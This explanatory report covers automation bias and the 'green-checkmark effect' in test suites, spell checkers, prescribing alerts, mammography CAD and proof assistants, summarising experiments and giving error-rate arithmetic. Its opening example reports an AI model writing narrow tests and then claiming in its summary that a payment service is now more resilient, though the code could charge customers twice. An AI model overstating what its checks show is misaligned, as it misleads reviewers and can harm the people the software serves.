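# Overreliance on Automated Checkers and the Green-Checkmark Effect

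## What an automated checker does and what a pass says

An automated checker is software that examines a piece of work and reports whether it meets a fixed condition. A word processor's spell checker is a familiar example. Programmers use test suites, which are collections of small programs that run code and compare its results with the expected ones. Hospitals use alert systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Some mathematicians use proof assistants, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A checker gives a *pass* when it reports that the work meets the condition or that it found nothing to flag. Some checkers mark a pass with a green tick, while others indicate it by showing nothing.

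Checkers catch many errors and apply the same rules to every document. Problems arise when someone who has not examined the work, and may not be able to, assumes that a pass covers something the checker did not test.

### A payment that goes through twice

*When the green check proves the wrong thing*, an article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes a case in which a developer asks an AI model to make a payment service retry failed calls to the payment provider. The model writes a short retry loop and a few tests, and claims in a summary that the service is now more resilient. Each test simulates a call that fails and then one that succeeds. The developer submits all of this as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. Continuous integration (CI), the system that builds each proposed change and runs its tests,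 shows green.

Suppose the provider receives the first request and charges the customer, but the confirmation comes back too late. The loop then sends the request again, and the customer may pay twice. Programmers usually guard against this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeated request. The tests never create this situation, because in them a failed call never charges the customer.

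The developer wants to know whether the service can retry a payment without charging anyone twice. The tests check a much narrower question, whether the function returns a success after one simulated failure. A pass means only that a run of the tests ended with no reported failures.

That last step matters, even though it looks trivial. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, a set of checks that software must clear before publication, that passed on checks it had never run. It finished in forty-eight seconds because half of its work was failing and the gate skipped it. *Silent Success* calls green "a two-symbol alphabet asked to carry three states". The three states are that the work is sound, that it is faulty, and that the checker has stopped examining anything. A gate that never reports a failure looks the same in the first state and the third.

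### The basic terms

The *checked property* is the exact condition that a checker tests, as opposed to what the user wants to know. In the payment case it is roughly "when the simulated provider fails once and then answers, the function returns a success". The *specification* is the written or formal statement of the requirements for the work. A decent specification for this code would include the rule that one order leads to at most one charge, however badly the network fails. If nobody writes that rule down, it is unlikely to be tested. As the IET article points out, AI makes the omission harder to spot because one model may write the code, the tests and the summary from the same unexamined assumption. A reviewer may then mistake the agreement between the three for corroboration.

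*Coverage* is the part of the possible errors, inputs or claims that a check examines. Programmers often use the word more narrowly, for the share of the lines of code that run during the tests. That figure can be misleading, because the payment tests could run every line of the retry loop without ever testing the case of the late confirmation. When a person has to carry out the check, wider coverage also makes it harder. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people can verify what a language model claims, gives the example of an organiser who has to approve a schedule. Confirming that one speaker's two sessions do not overlap is easy, but it exposes only that kind of clash. Checking the whole schedule would expose more errors but might take more attention or expertise than the organiser has.

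The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a pass to mean what it is supposed to mean: the checker's code, assumptions, definitions and inputs. For the payment tests, it includes the testing software, the script that starts the tests, and the simulated provider, which must resemble the real one in the ways that matter to the tests.

A *false pass* is a pass given to work that contains an error the user cares about. It can happen because the trusted base is broken, as with the release gate, or because the error lies outside the coverage of a checker that works as intended. Whether a pass is false depends on what the user cares about, so a green tick on the retry code is a false pass for someone worried about double charges but accurate for someone who only wanted to know that the loop runs. A *false alarm* is a failure reported for sound work, for instance when a test times out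 after one second because the machine running it is slow.

The same vocabulary fits checkers that otherwise have little in common.

| Checker | The user wants to know | Checked property | Trusted base | False pass | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | Does the text say what I meant? | Every word is in the word list | Word list, language setting | "form" typed for "from" | An unusual surname, underlined |
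| Test suite | Will the code behave correctly in use? | The code gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Tests, simulated services, the script that runs them | The double charge | A time limit too short for a slow machine |
| Prescribing alert | Is this medicine safe for this patient? | The prescription matches no stored warning rule | Drug rules, patient record | No alert for a harmful medicine | An alert for a safe medicine |
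| Proof assistant | Is the theorem I have in mind true? | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | Core checking program, axioms, definitions | A valid proof of a mistranslated theorem | A sound argument, rejected for a step left implicit |

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a simulated prescribing system. If the system suspected an error after the user entered a prescription, it showed a warning describing the problem. The user could then remove the medicine or override the alert and give a reason. If the system found nothing wrong, it showed no message. A user who sees no warning cannot tell from the screen whether the system checked the medicine against the patient's condition and found no conflict, or has no rule for that combination.

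Among automated checkers, proof assistants have the widest coverage. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026 by the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean's own language. The converted code passed its test suite, which shows that it worked on the inputs in the suite. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input, which no finite list of tests can do for a program that accepts files of any length. The proof shows that the code satisfies a formal statement of correctness, but someone still has to write the right statement.

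The part of Lean that has to be trusted is also unusually small. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, describes it as a kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Nobody needs to trust a proof beforehand, so it makes no difference whether it came from a professor or a chatbot. Even so, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof.

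### Automation bias

Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people use an automated cue as a substitute for searching and judging for themselves. The concept grew out of aviation. Investigators had attributed many accidents to human error, and the industry and its regulators responded by automating more of the cockpit, from fuel calculations to fault detection. The psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center and San Jose State University, spent several years studying how people worked with such aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, grants that the aids are generally accurate and that airplanes fly safely with them, but warns that they may end up "creating new types of, and different opportunities for, human errors".

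Researchers have since organised their work around two types of human error. A person makes an *omission error* by missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A person makes a *commission error* by acting on an aid's wrong advice or false alarm, either without looking at other evidence or despite evidence against it. A false pass is the checker's own mistake, and it leads to an omission error only if the person also misses the problem. A reviewer who spots the double charge despite the green tick has made no error.

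Commission errors can do harm on a large scale. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), cites the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that involved no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People kept believing the system despite substantial evidence against it, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

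Most of the research still comes from aviation and process control (the running of industrial plants), as Lyell and colleagues note. Medicine took up the subject later. In 2017 they knew of no earlier test of automation bias in electronic prescribing, even though prescribing alerts were already among the most common forms of computer advice doctors received. That history affects how far the older findings apply to code review, because a pilot watches gauges that move continuously and has seconds to react, while a code reviewer has a finished document and, in principle, hours to read it.

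### More work than anyone can read

In practice the reviewer's time is usually limited. AI has made work easy to produce without making it much easier to read. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, describes how generating material takes almost no effort, while the time needed to verify it grows with the volume.

Software teams feel this most. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull requests increasing faster than people's capacity to review them, and warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews. Each review may also take longer. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the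 Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, argues that code now appears faster than developers can read it. He cites as support a paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which uses records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. He concedes that their data also disproved one of his claims.

Many AI-written changes seem to get no human reader. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular software projects and found that 84 per cent had either no recorded review or reviews only by other AI agents. The share that no person read is probably lower, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

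Mathematicians had a version of this problem before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which nobody can personally verify every result, so most researchers take most of the literature on trust.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a useful check needs a known chance of exposing an error, and the person using it must be able to carry it out. Almost anyone can look for a green tick, but whether that check has a known chance of exposing an error depends on the checker's coverage, which the tick does not show.

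AI-written code also removes an older safeguard. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the attempt fails. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, observes that someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed CI faces no such test, and may approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it. Language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, so a quick reading also gives the reviewer little warning of errors, and the CI pass may seem like the strongest evidence available.

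Some people want to remove human reviewers altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck on AI's productivity gains and people who want a human accountable at every step. Companies including OpenAI and StrongDM have built agent-driven "factories" that develop software with little or no human involvement, so automated checks and AI reviewers have to do nearly all the checking there.

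### The green-checkmark effect

In this report, the *green-checkmark effect* means treating a pass as evidence for more than was checked, and searching less for errors as a result. The phrase is a descriptive label and does not appear to be an established term in the research literature, though engineers and teachers use the image informally. The IET article uses the phrase "green check", and a university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns that a "green checkmark" can certify the wrong theorem when the original is mistranslated into formal language.

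Established research on automation bias explains the reduced search. The older work closest to the inflated reading of a pass concerns web assurance seals, the badges online shops use to advertise that an outside body has vouched for them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites early studies in which users commonly relied too much on these seals and misunderstood what they assured.

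A "verified" label on study materials works in a similar way. Students in *Verified, not generated* treated it as a credibility cue, a quick signal they could use in place of systematic checking. This was reasonable in their case because a tutor they knew had done the checking. The study warns that such a label can remain after the checking has become cursory. A CI tick is less likely to go stale in this way because software issues it afresh for every change, but a reviewer has no familiar tutor to ask what it covers.

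*Overreliance*, the broader term, means depending on a checker more than its accuracy and coverage justify. People who overrely on a checker may search less for errors when it flags nothing, assume that a pass covers claims the checker never examined, or gradually lose the skill to interpret a failure. It is also unclear whether automated checking removes the work of verification or shifts it to whoever has to judge the specification, the tests and the trusted base.

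## Searching less when the checker finds nothing

A warning about a dangerous prescription gives a doctor a specific problem to review and a decision to make. When the alert system finds nothing, the doctor must decide without a prompt whether to keep looking. The lack of a warning can then act as an automated cue, just as a warning does, and lead the doctor to rely on the system's search instead of doing their own.

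Experience tends to strengthen the habit of searching less after a pass. If a checker is usually right, people who search again usually find nothing, and the extra work looks wasted. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier research in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias, which leaves people less able to catch the rare failure. People also get little feedback about false passes. Someone whose spell checker misses a wrong word may not find out unless a reader complains.

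### Reliance and compliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* means responding to an alarm as if a problem exists, as when a driver brakes because a collision warning sounds. *Reliance* means taking no precautions while the system is silent, as when a driver stops watching the car ahead because no warning has sounded. Misplaced compliance leads to commission errors, and misplaced reliance leads to omission errors.

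In principle, how much people comply with an alarm and how much they rely on its silence should depend on different probabilities. Compliance should depend on P(problem | alarm), the chance that a problem exists when the alarm sounds. Reliance should depend on P(no problem | silence), the chance that no problem exists when the alarm is silent. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast has a low P(problem | alarm), but its silence may still be excellent evidence that the kitchen is not on fire, so its owner could reasonably rely on the silence while doubting the alarms.

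False alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance. In a later experiment, 60 undergraduates looked at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and reported whether the grid contained a 3. Before each image, a red cue predicted a 3 or a green cue predicted none. For two of the four groups, the green cues were right 90 per cent of the time, while the red cues were right either 95 or 75 per cent of the time. When the red cues were right 95 per cent of the time, a green cue made students clearly less ready to report a 3 than they were in rounds without cues. When the red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, the green cues had no significant effect, although they were just as accurate.

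In the other two groups, the experimenters varied the accuracy of the green cues and detected no reverse effect on compliance with the red ones, though with about 15 people in each group they could have missed a small effect. A common explanation for this asymmetry, that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, cannot fully account for it here, because the students saw a coloured cue every time and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They may have been more afraid of missing a target than of reporting one that was not there.

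If the finding carries over to software, people can come to rely on a checker because it seldom raises false alarms, regardless of how much a pass tells them about the code. They could then come to rely on a test suite that tests almost nothing, since it has few chances to raise a false alarm.

### Strong writers and the spell checker

Researchers used spelling and grammar software in an early test of how people handle errors that a checker misses. They asked 65 students at an American university to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the language checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained fifteen test items: five real errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on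 a university admissions test.

When Word flagged a real error, both groups benefited, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. False flags hurt both groups about equally, because students changed correct sentences. Word also overlooked some errors, and the stronger writers found many more of these than the weaker writers did when the checker was off. Surprisingly, they left about twice as many in the letter when it was on, and lost their advantage.

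Lack of skill cannot explain this result, because equally strong writers without the software caught more of the same errors. The experimenters had set out to warn weaker writers about language checkers but concluded that all writers needed the warning.

The experiment was small, and the doubling is based on the stronger writers among only 28 people who worked without the checker. All the participants were students, and they edited a single letter. The experimenters chose the letter's real errors so that Word would miss half of them. This may have been realistic at the time, since Word 2003 had found only six of twenty common grammar errors in an earlier test. The results show only which errors remained in the letter, not whether the students skimmed the unmarked sentences or read them carefully and still saw nothing wrong.

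### Prescriptions without an alert

Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each student entered prescriptions for nine invented patients, and each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students knew they had no alert system for three of the patients. For another three, the system flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

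Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1 per cent of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3 per cent, but when the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine, students missed it in 77.8 per cent of scenarios. Because students did worse with a failed system than with no alerts, the system's overall benefit depends on how often it fails.

The experimenters told the students that the system was highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check it against a drug reference built into the software and follow the reference if the two disagreed. This advice did not prevent the omission errors. Students also overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient already took the medicine regularly, and these overrides accounted for the 8.3 per cent of errors that remained when the alerts were correct. Some students evidently had trouble recognising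 when the system was right as well as when it was wrong.

The 77.8 per cent figure needs careful reading because the false alarm appeared in the same scenarios as the missing alert. A student who removed the safe medicine may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking for another. The increase of 28.7 percentage points over working without alerts may therefore combine the effects of the false alarm and the missing alert, which the design cannot separate. The design also does not measure how people respond to a completely silent system.

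The system also gave wrong advice in half the scenarios where it was active. This high failure rate makes the experiment a poor guide to how many patients automation bias harms in practice. If accuracy does increase automation bias, the experiment may even understate how much people come to rely on a system that almost never fails. The participants were inexperienced. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. Their mistakes also harmed nobody. Lyell and colleagues decline to estimate a rate for working doctors.

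### Mammograms with no marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of an X-ray that may show cancer, so that a human reader looks there. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied working professionals, and some of their cases had no marks. An earlier evaluation had found that the software they studied marked around 90 per cent of cancers. The software also placed about two marks on the average case, most of them on harmless features.

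In a British trial with 50 readers, these marks had made no significant difference to average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what happened when the software failed, but the trial contained too few failures to tell. They assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's output. These readers did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 others to judge the same cases without it, to find out whether the cases were too hard.

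The table shows how often the readers correctly recalled a patient with cancer for further tests.

| What the software did with the cancer | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest, at 25 percentage points, where the software had marked nothing. It was 13 points where the software had marked only the wrong areas. The cases with no marks avoid the complication in the prescribing experiment, because no false mark could have led the reader to stop searching the X-ray.

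Many of the cancers were hard to see. With the help of six experienced readers, Alberdi and colleagues identified six that were probably undetectable on the X-rays, including four that the software had not marked. When they excluded all six, readers with the software recalled 33 per cent of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54 per cent for readers without it. The difficulty of the cases therefore explains part of the poor performance but not the difference between the groups.

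The main weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers in the first group were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the second. The second group also recalled more of the correctly marked cancers and slightly more of the healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they raise the possibility that the second group was readier to recall patients in general. That would explain part of the gap on the unmarked cancers, and perhaps more of it than first appears, because readiness to recall might matter most in the hardest cases.

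The software's failures were also artificially frequent. It had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, compared with about a third or fewer in the trial's own sets of cases. The readers who saw its output had all taken part in that trial and knew the software to be sensitive, and nobody warned them that it would now do much worse. Some did not notice, and five of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards thought the marks had been more useful than before.

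Relying on a lack of marks also had benefits. Among healthy patients whose X-rays had no marks, readers with the software made the right decision 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent without it. In the original trial, when readers were unsure about a healthy patient, they tended to come closer to the right decision with the software's output than without it. Relying on a lack of marks was reasonable because, although the software marked most healthy patients, those it left unmarked were rarely ill. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, between 6 and 11 of the unmarked patients were healthy and only one or two had cancer. The readers seem to have resembled the owner of the smoke detector, who doubts the alarms but trusts the silence, more than the students with their coloured cues did. The readers had more experience with their tool, which may explain the difference.

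### Why people search less

The letter and prescribing experiments rule out two simple explanations. The stronger writers had the skill to find the errors, and the medical students knew that the system could fail. Researchers have proposed several other causes, which are harder to tell apart.

One possible cause is *saved effort*. Reading every sentence or looking up every medicine is tedious, and a pass from the checker gives people an excuse to stop. If this were the main cause, people might rely on a checker more when the work is longer. Lyell and colleagues compared lists of three medicines with lists of eight. When the alert was missing, students overlooked the dangerous medicine in 79.2 per cent of the short scenarios and 75 per cent of the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But students working without alerts did about equally well on both lengths, so the longer lists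 may not have been hard enough to test the idea.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted faults, from duplicated code to logic bugs. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a ChatGPT review, which had found 42 per cent of the planted faults on average. Developers who started with ChatGPT's review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found few further planted faults. They reported a median of 50 per cent of the faults, the same as developers who worked without help.

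The reviewers did not save time by searching less widely. Reviews that began with ChatGPT's comments took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for those done entirely by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers needed the time to read the comments and check them against the code. Reviewers can therefore neglect the unflagged parts of a program without being lazy, because the flagged parts take up their attention. The study compared only 24 reviews of each kind. This explanation also does not fit a completely clean result, where there are no comments to read and reviewers may plausibly search less to save effort.

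Another explanation is *shared responsibility*, in which people treat the checker as a second pair of eyes and leave part of the job to it. Lyell and colleagues describe how an alert system intended as an extra layer of defence can replace the doctor's own search. People might also search carelessly if they know that a checker will follow, but this prospect evidently did not ruin the first search in a study of mammograms. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes two experiments, one of which compared participants who saw the computer's marks together with the mammogram and participants who had to search it before seeing the marks. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, although they missed slightly more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11 per cent compared with 6 per cent).

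That result is weak evidence about people who have already seen a pass. An experiment that measured shared responsibility directly would have to vary who is held responsible for a missed error, and neither the letter experiment nor the prescribing and mammography studies did this.

A person may also look at information without taking it in. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after opening everything they needed to recognise the mistake. Someone judging these people by a log of the pages they opened would think they had checked carefully.

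In the mammography study, the absence of marks may instead have changed how readers judged what they saw, without shortening their search. The researchers had told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, so those who complied had finished most of their search by the time they noticed that a case had no marks. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers saw an abnormality and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The recorded decisions don't show whether a reader dismissed an abnormality or never saw it. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a longer search would not help a reader who had already seen the abnormality and dismissed it.

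Eye tracking can at least show where people look, but the results so far are mixed. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, cites a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the areas with lesions, and made more accurate diagnoses. In the pilot itself, the readers' gaze changed differently, and they took longer with the computer's help. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* reports that experts reading dental X-rays spent a median of 54 seconds looking at the image with AI support and 49 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

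Gommers and colleagues' result suggests that searching less is not always a fault, because looking at less of the image can be efficient when the checker points to the right place. Searching less is dangerous when the problem is somewhere else, and an average over all cases can hide those cases, as it may have done in the British mammography trial.

### People using AI-based checkers

The most direct test of an AI checker would give the same faulty work to two groups, one with a checker that misses the fault and one with no checker. The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues comes close, but ChatGPT's reviews usually flagged something, so it does not test what happens when the checker finds nothing. The experiment also used a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover other tasks, but most of their evidence is less direct.

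*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied professional translators who corrected machine translations from English. Some saw highlights on words that were likely to be wrong, and others saw plain text. A missing highlight suggests that the checker found no problem, so translators might neglect unhighlighted text. Those working into Dutch did shift their attention. With highlights from an AI error detector, they changed highlighted text at 3.4 times the rate of other text, while those who saw plain text changed the same passages at 2.3 times the rate of the rest. The Dutch translators with highlights also made about a third fewer changes overall than those without.

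The translators working into Italian, by contrast, made more than twice as many changes when they had highlights. With three translators for each type of highlight in each language, it is hard to tell how much of this reflects the languages and how much the individuals. Sarti and colleagues had also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of them. Since the highlights covered most of these errors, this mainly shows that correct flags help. Some translators said they went back to checking every sentence after noticing errors that weren't highlighted, so people who see a checker miss something can start searching for themselves again.

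In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people recruited online eight claims each. An AI fact-checking system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same page, and could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Among those who saw only the verdict and the percentage, 83 per cent opened all the evidence. When the system also explained its reasoning, the figure fell to 55 or 57 per cent, depending on the type of explanation.

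People therefore looked at less evidence when the AI gave them reasons, but they did not clearly make more mistakes as a result. When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants across all the groups used it 35.7 per cent of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less, though the correlation was small and does not show which caused the other. Every participant had an AI verdict, so the experiment cannot show whether people search less with an AI checker than without one. The setting also made checking unusually easy. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where people had to click external links to see the evidence, they did so only 10 to 28 per cent of the time.

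Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against the data behind it. Participants could ask an AI for an automatic verdict, discuss a claim with a chatbot, or inspect the data themselves in tables and charts. Most kept checking after the AI answered. Participants built a chart after an automatic check 55 times. One person avoided the AI tools entirely when verifying claims, and one stopped using the automatic check after it gave a wrong verdict early on.

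Even with this extra work, participants had trouble with misleading claims. The automatic check labelled them correctly in 41 per cent of cases and the participants in 52 per cent, and both mostly erred by calling a misleading claim "verified". Most of the trouble came from one claim, in an article that correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating and then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious stories. A participant who charted the ratings would confirm the statistic without testing the conclusion.

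The similar error rates don't establish that people copied the AI, because the study had no group without it. Participants might have fallen for the same claim unaided. The sample was also small, with 29 verdicts on misleading claims, and most participants were highly educated people who used AI nearly every day.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for information with a chatbot and could use fact-checking tools. Although 87 per cent used at least one tool, some still relied on the chatbot too much, so counting checks may not show whether people relied on it appropriately. Some participants did no fact-checking, and others asked the chatbot to check its own answer. The AI was mainly the source of the information, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people respond to a separate checker.

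## How much confidence a pass deserves

Whether searching less after a pass is overreliance depends on how often work that passes the checker still contains an error. Anyone can estimate this from roughly how often the work contains errors and what share of them the checker catches.

### From error rates to the meaning of a pass

Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 pieces of work, and 300 of them contain an error. A checker catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound work. It fails 270 of the faulty pieces and passes 30. It fails 35 of the 700 sound pieces and passes 665. Of the 695 pieces it passes, 30 (4.3 per cent) contain an error.

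The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *e* is the share of work that contains an error, *c* the checker's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

P(error | pass) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The catch rate has to count every error the user cares about, including kinds the checker doesn't look for. Suppose the checker looks only for kinds that make up 40 per cent of the errors, and catches 90 per cent of those. Its overall catch rate is then 36 per cent. It lets 192 faulty pieces through, so about 22 per cent of its 857 passes hide an error. Someone who used 90 per cent as the overall catch rate would underestimate that risk by a factor of five.

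The table shows the share of passes that hide an error, with the false-alarm rate still at 5 per cent.

| Work that contains an error | Checker catches 90% of all errors | Checker catches 36% of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 60% | 14% | 50% |

A pass therefore deserves more confidence on work from a careful source than on work from a careless one. False alarms hardly change how much confidence it deserves. In the first example, 4.1 per cent of passed work would contain an error if the checker never raised a false alarm, and 5.1 per cent would if it wrongly failed a fifth of all sound work. The students who stopped relying on accurate green cues because the red ones were often wrong had little reason to do so.

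On these figures, a reviewer who finds half of the remaining errors would have to examine about 46 passes from the better checker to find one error, but only about nine from the checker with narrow coverage. Forty-six reviews may be too many to catch a typing error but well worth doing to catch an error that could make a payment service charge customers twice.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves, also have to decide whether to keep working once their own tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined what they gained by continuing. In 386 new runs, stopping once the same code had passed twice cut computing costs by 23 per cent and the share of tasks solved by 1 percentage point, though the experiment could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. One model's later changes broke more solutions than they repaired, so it did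 better by stopping.

Few users know a checker's real catch rate, and the best substitute is to have people examine a sample of passes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for a well-known set of programming tasks in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review nearly 300 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for their strictness (they accepted only 68 per cent of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Some rejected changes had bugs, and others were badly written, which the tests did not examine. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor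 would.

A pass can still deserve some weight when the checker's makers tell people to give it none. The mammography software's instructions told readers to consider its marks but not their absence. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, argue that ignoring the absence of marks may be psychologically impossible, and also wrong in principle if unmarked patients are less likely to have cancer. They suggest teaching readers roughly how much weight to give that absence.

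### Errors that escape both the checker and the person

An error that gets past the checker does no harm if the person then finds it. If people correct everything the checker flags, the chance that an error escapes is

P(error escapes) = P(checker misses it) × P(person misses it | pass)

If a reviewer working alone misses half of all errors, adding a checker that misses 10 per cent lets 5 per cent escape, provided the reviewer stays as careful as before. If the reviewer searches less after a pass and misses 80 per cent of the remaining errors, 8 per cent escape, which is still far better than 50 per cent. The checker with narrow coverage misses 64 per cent of errors. A reviewer who stayed careful while using it would let 32 per cent escape, but one who missed 80 per cent after a pass would let 51 per cent escape, slightly more than with no checker.

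These examples assume that the errors a checker misses are no harder for people to find than the ones it catches. In the British mammography trial they were much harder. Each of the 50 readers judged 60 cancers with and without the software. Without it, they missed 24.7 per cent on average. The software failed to mark 15 of the 60, or 25 per cent, according to Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, a reader working alone and the software would both have missed about 6 per cent of the cancers, but on average they both missed 14.3 per cent. Readers working alone missed about 57 per cent of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 14 per cent of those it marked.

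Reliance on the software cannot explain the 57 per cent, because these readers were not using it. The cancers were hard to see. Reviewers will therefore probably miss many of the errors that remain after a pass, even if they search as carefully as ever.

Reducing this overlap could also improve checkers. Alberdi and colleagues propose making the software more sensitive to the cancers readers tend to miss, which could help even if its average catch rate stayed the same. A spell checker that catches only misspellings its user would notice anyway saves some time but prevents few errors.

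### When people would do better without the checker

The experiment by Lyell and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how bad an alert system must be before it does more harm than good. Students missed 49.1 per cent of the errors without alerts, 8.3 per cent with correct alerts and 77.8 per cent when the alert was missing. If the system misses a share *m* of the errors, its users do as well as people without it when

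8.3(1 − m) + 77.8m = 49.1

This gives m ≈ 0.59, so in that setting a checker that caught more than about 41 per cent of errors would still have reduced the number that students missed. The threshold is below half because a correct alert reduced a student's chance of missing the error by 40.8 percentage points, while a missing alert increased it by only 28.7.

The most important assumption is that people stay equally vigilant however often the system fails. In practice, they would probably search less if it almost never failed, and might search more if they noticed that it usually failed.

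The worst case shows how much this matters. If nobody ever found an error without an alert, 100 would replace 77.8 in the equation, and the system would have to catch a little over 55 per cent of errors to be worth having. If it caught 95 per cent, users would miss about 13 per cent of errors, compared with 49.1 per cent without the system. Complacency about a very accurate checker can therefore cause far fewer missed errors than the checker prevents, as long as its accuracy holds for all the errors that matter.

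The experiment also favoured the system because the researchers assigned scenarios to conditions at random, which made the errors it caught as hard as those it missed. A real system may mostly catch easy errors. If students working alone would have missed only 25 per cent of the errors it caught, each catch would save 16.7 points instead of 40.8. With the same loss from each missing alert, the system would have to catch about 63 per cent of errors to break even.

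The equation also omits the harm from false alarms. When the system wrongly flagged a safe medicine, students left it out in 64.3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 7.4 per cent in scenarios without alerts. The equation gives a potentially lethal error the same weight as any other, although a hospital might reject a system that prevented many minor mistakes but caused a few fatal ones.

### An average that hides harm

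The break-even point also depends on the user's skill. A checker helps when it catches errors the user would have missed, and hurts when the user relies on it and misses errors they would otherwise have found. Skilled users find more errors on their own, so they benefit less from a checker and lose more by relying on it. A checker could therefore help novices and hinder experts while barely changing average performance.

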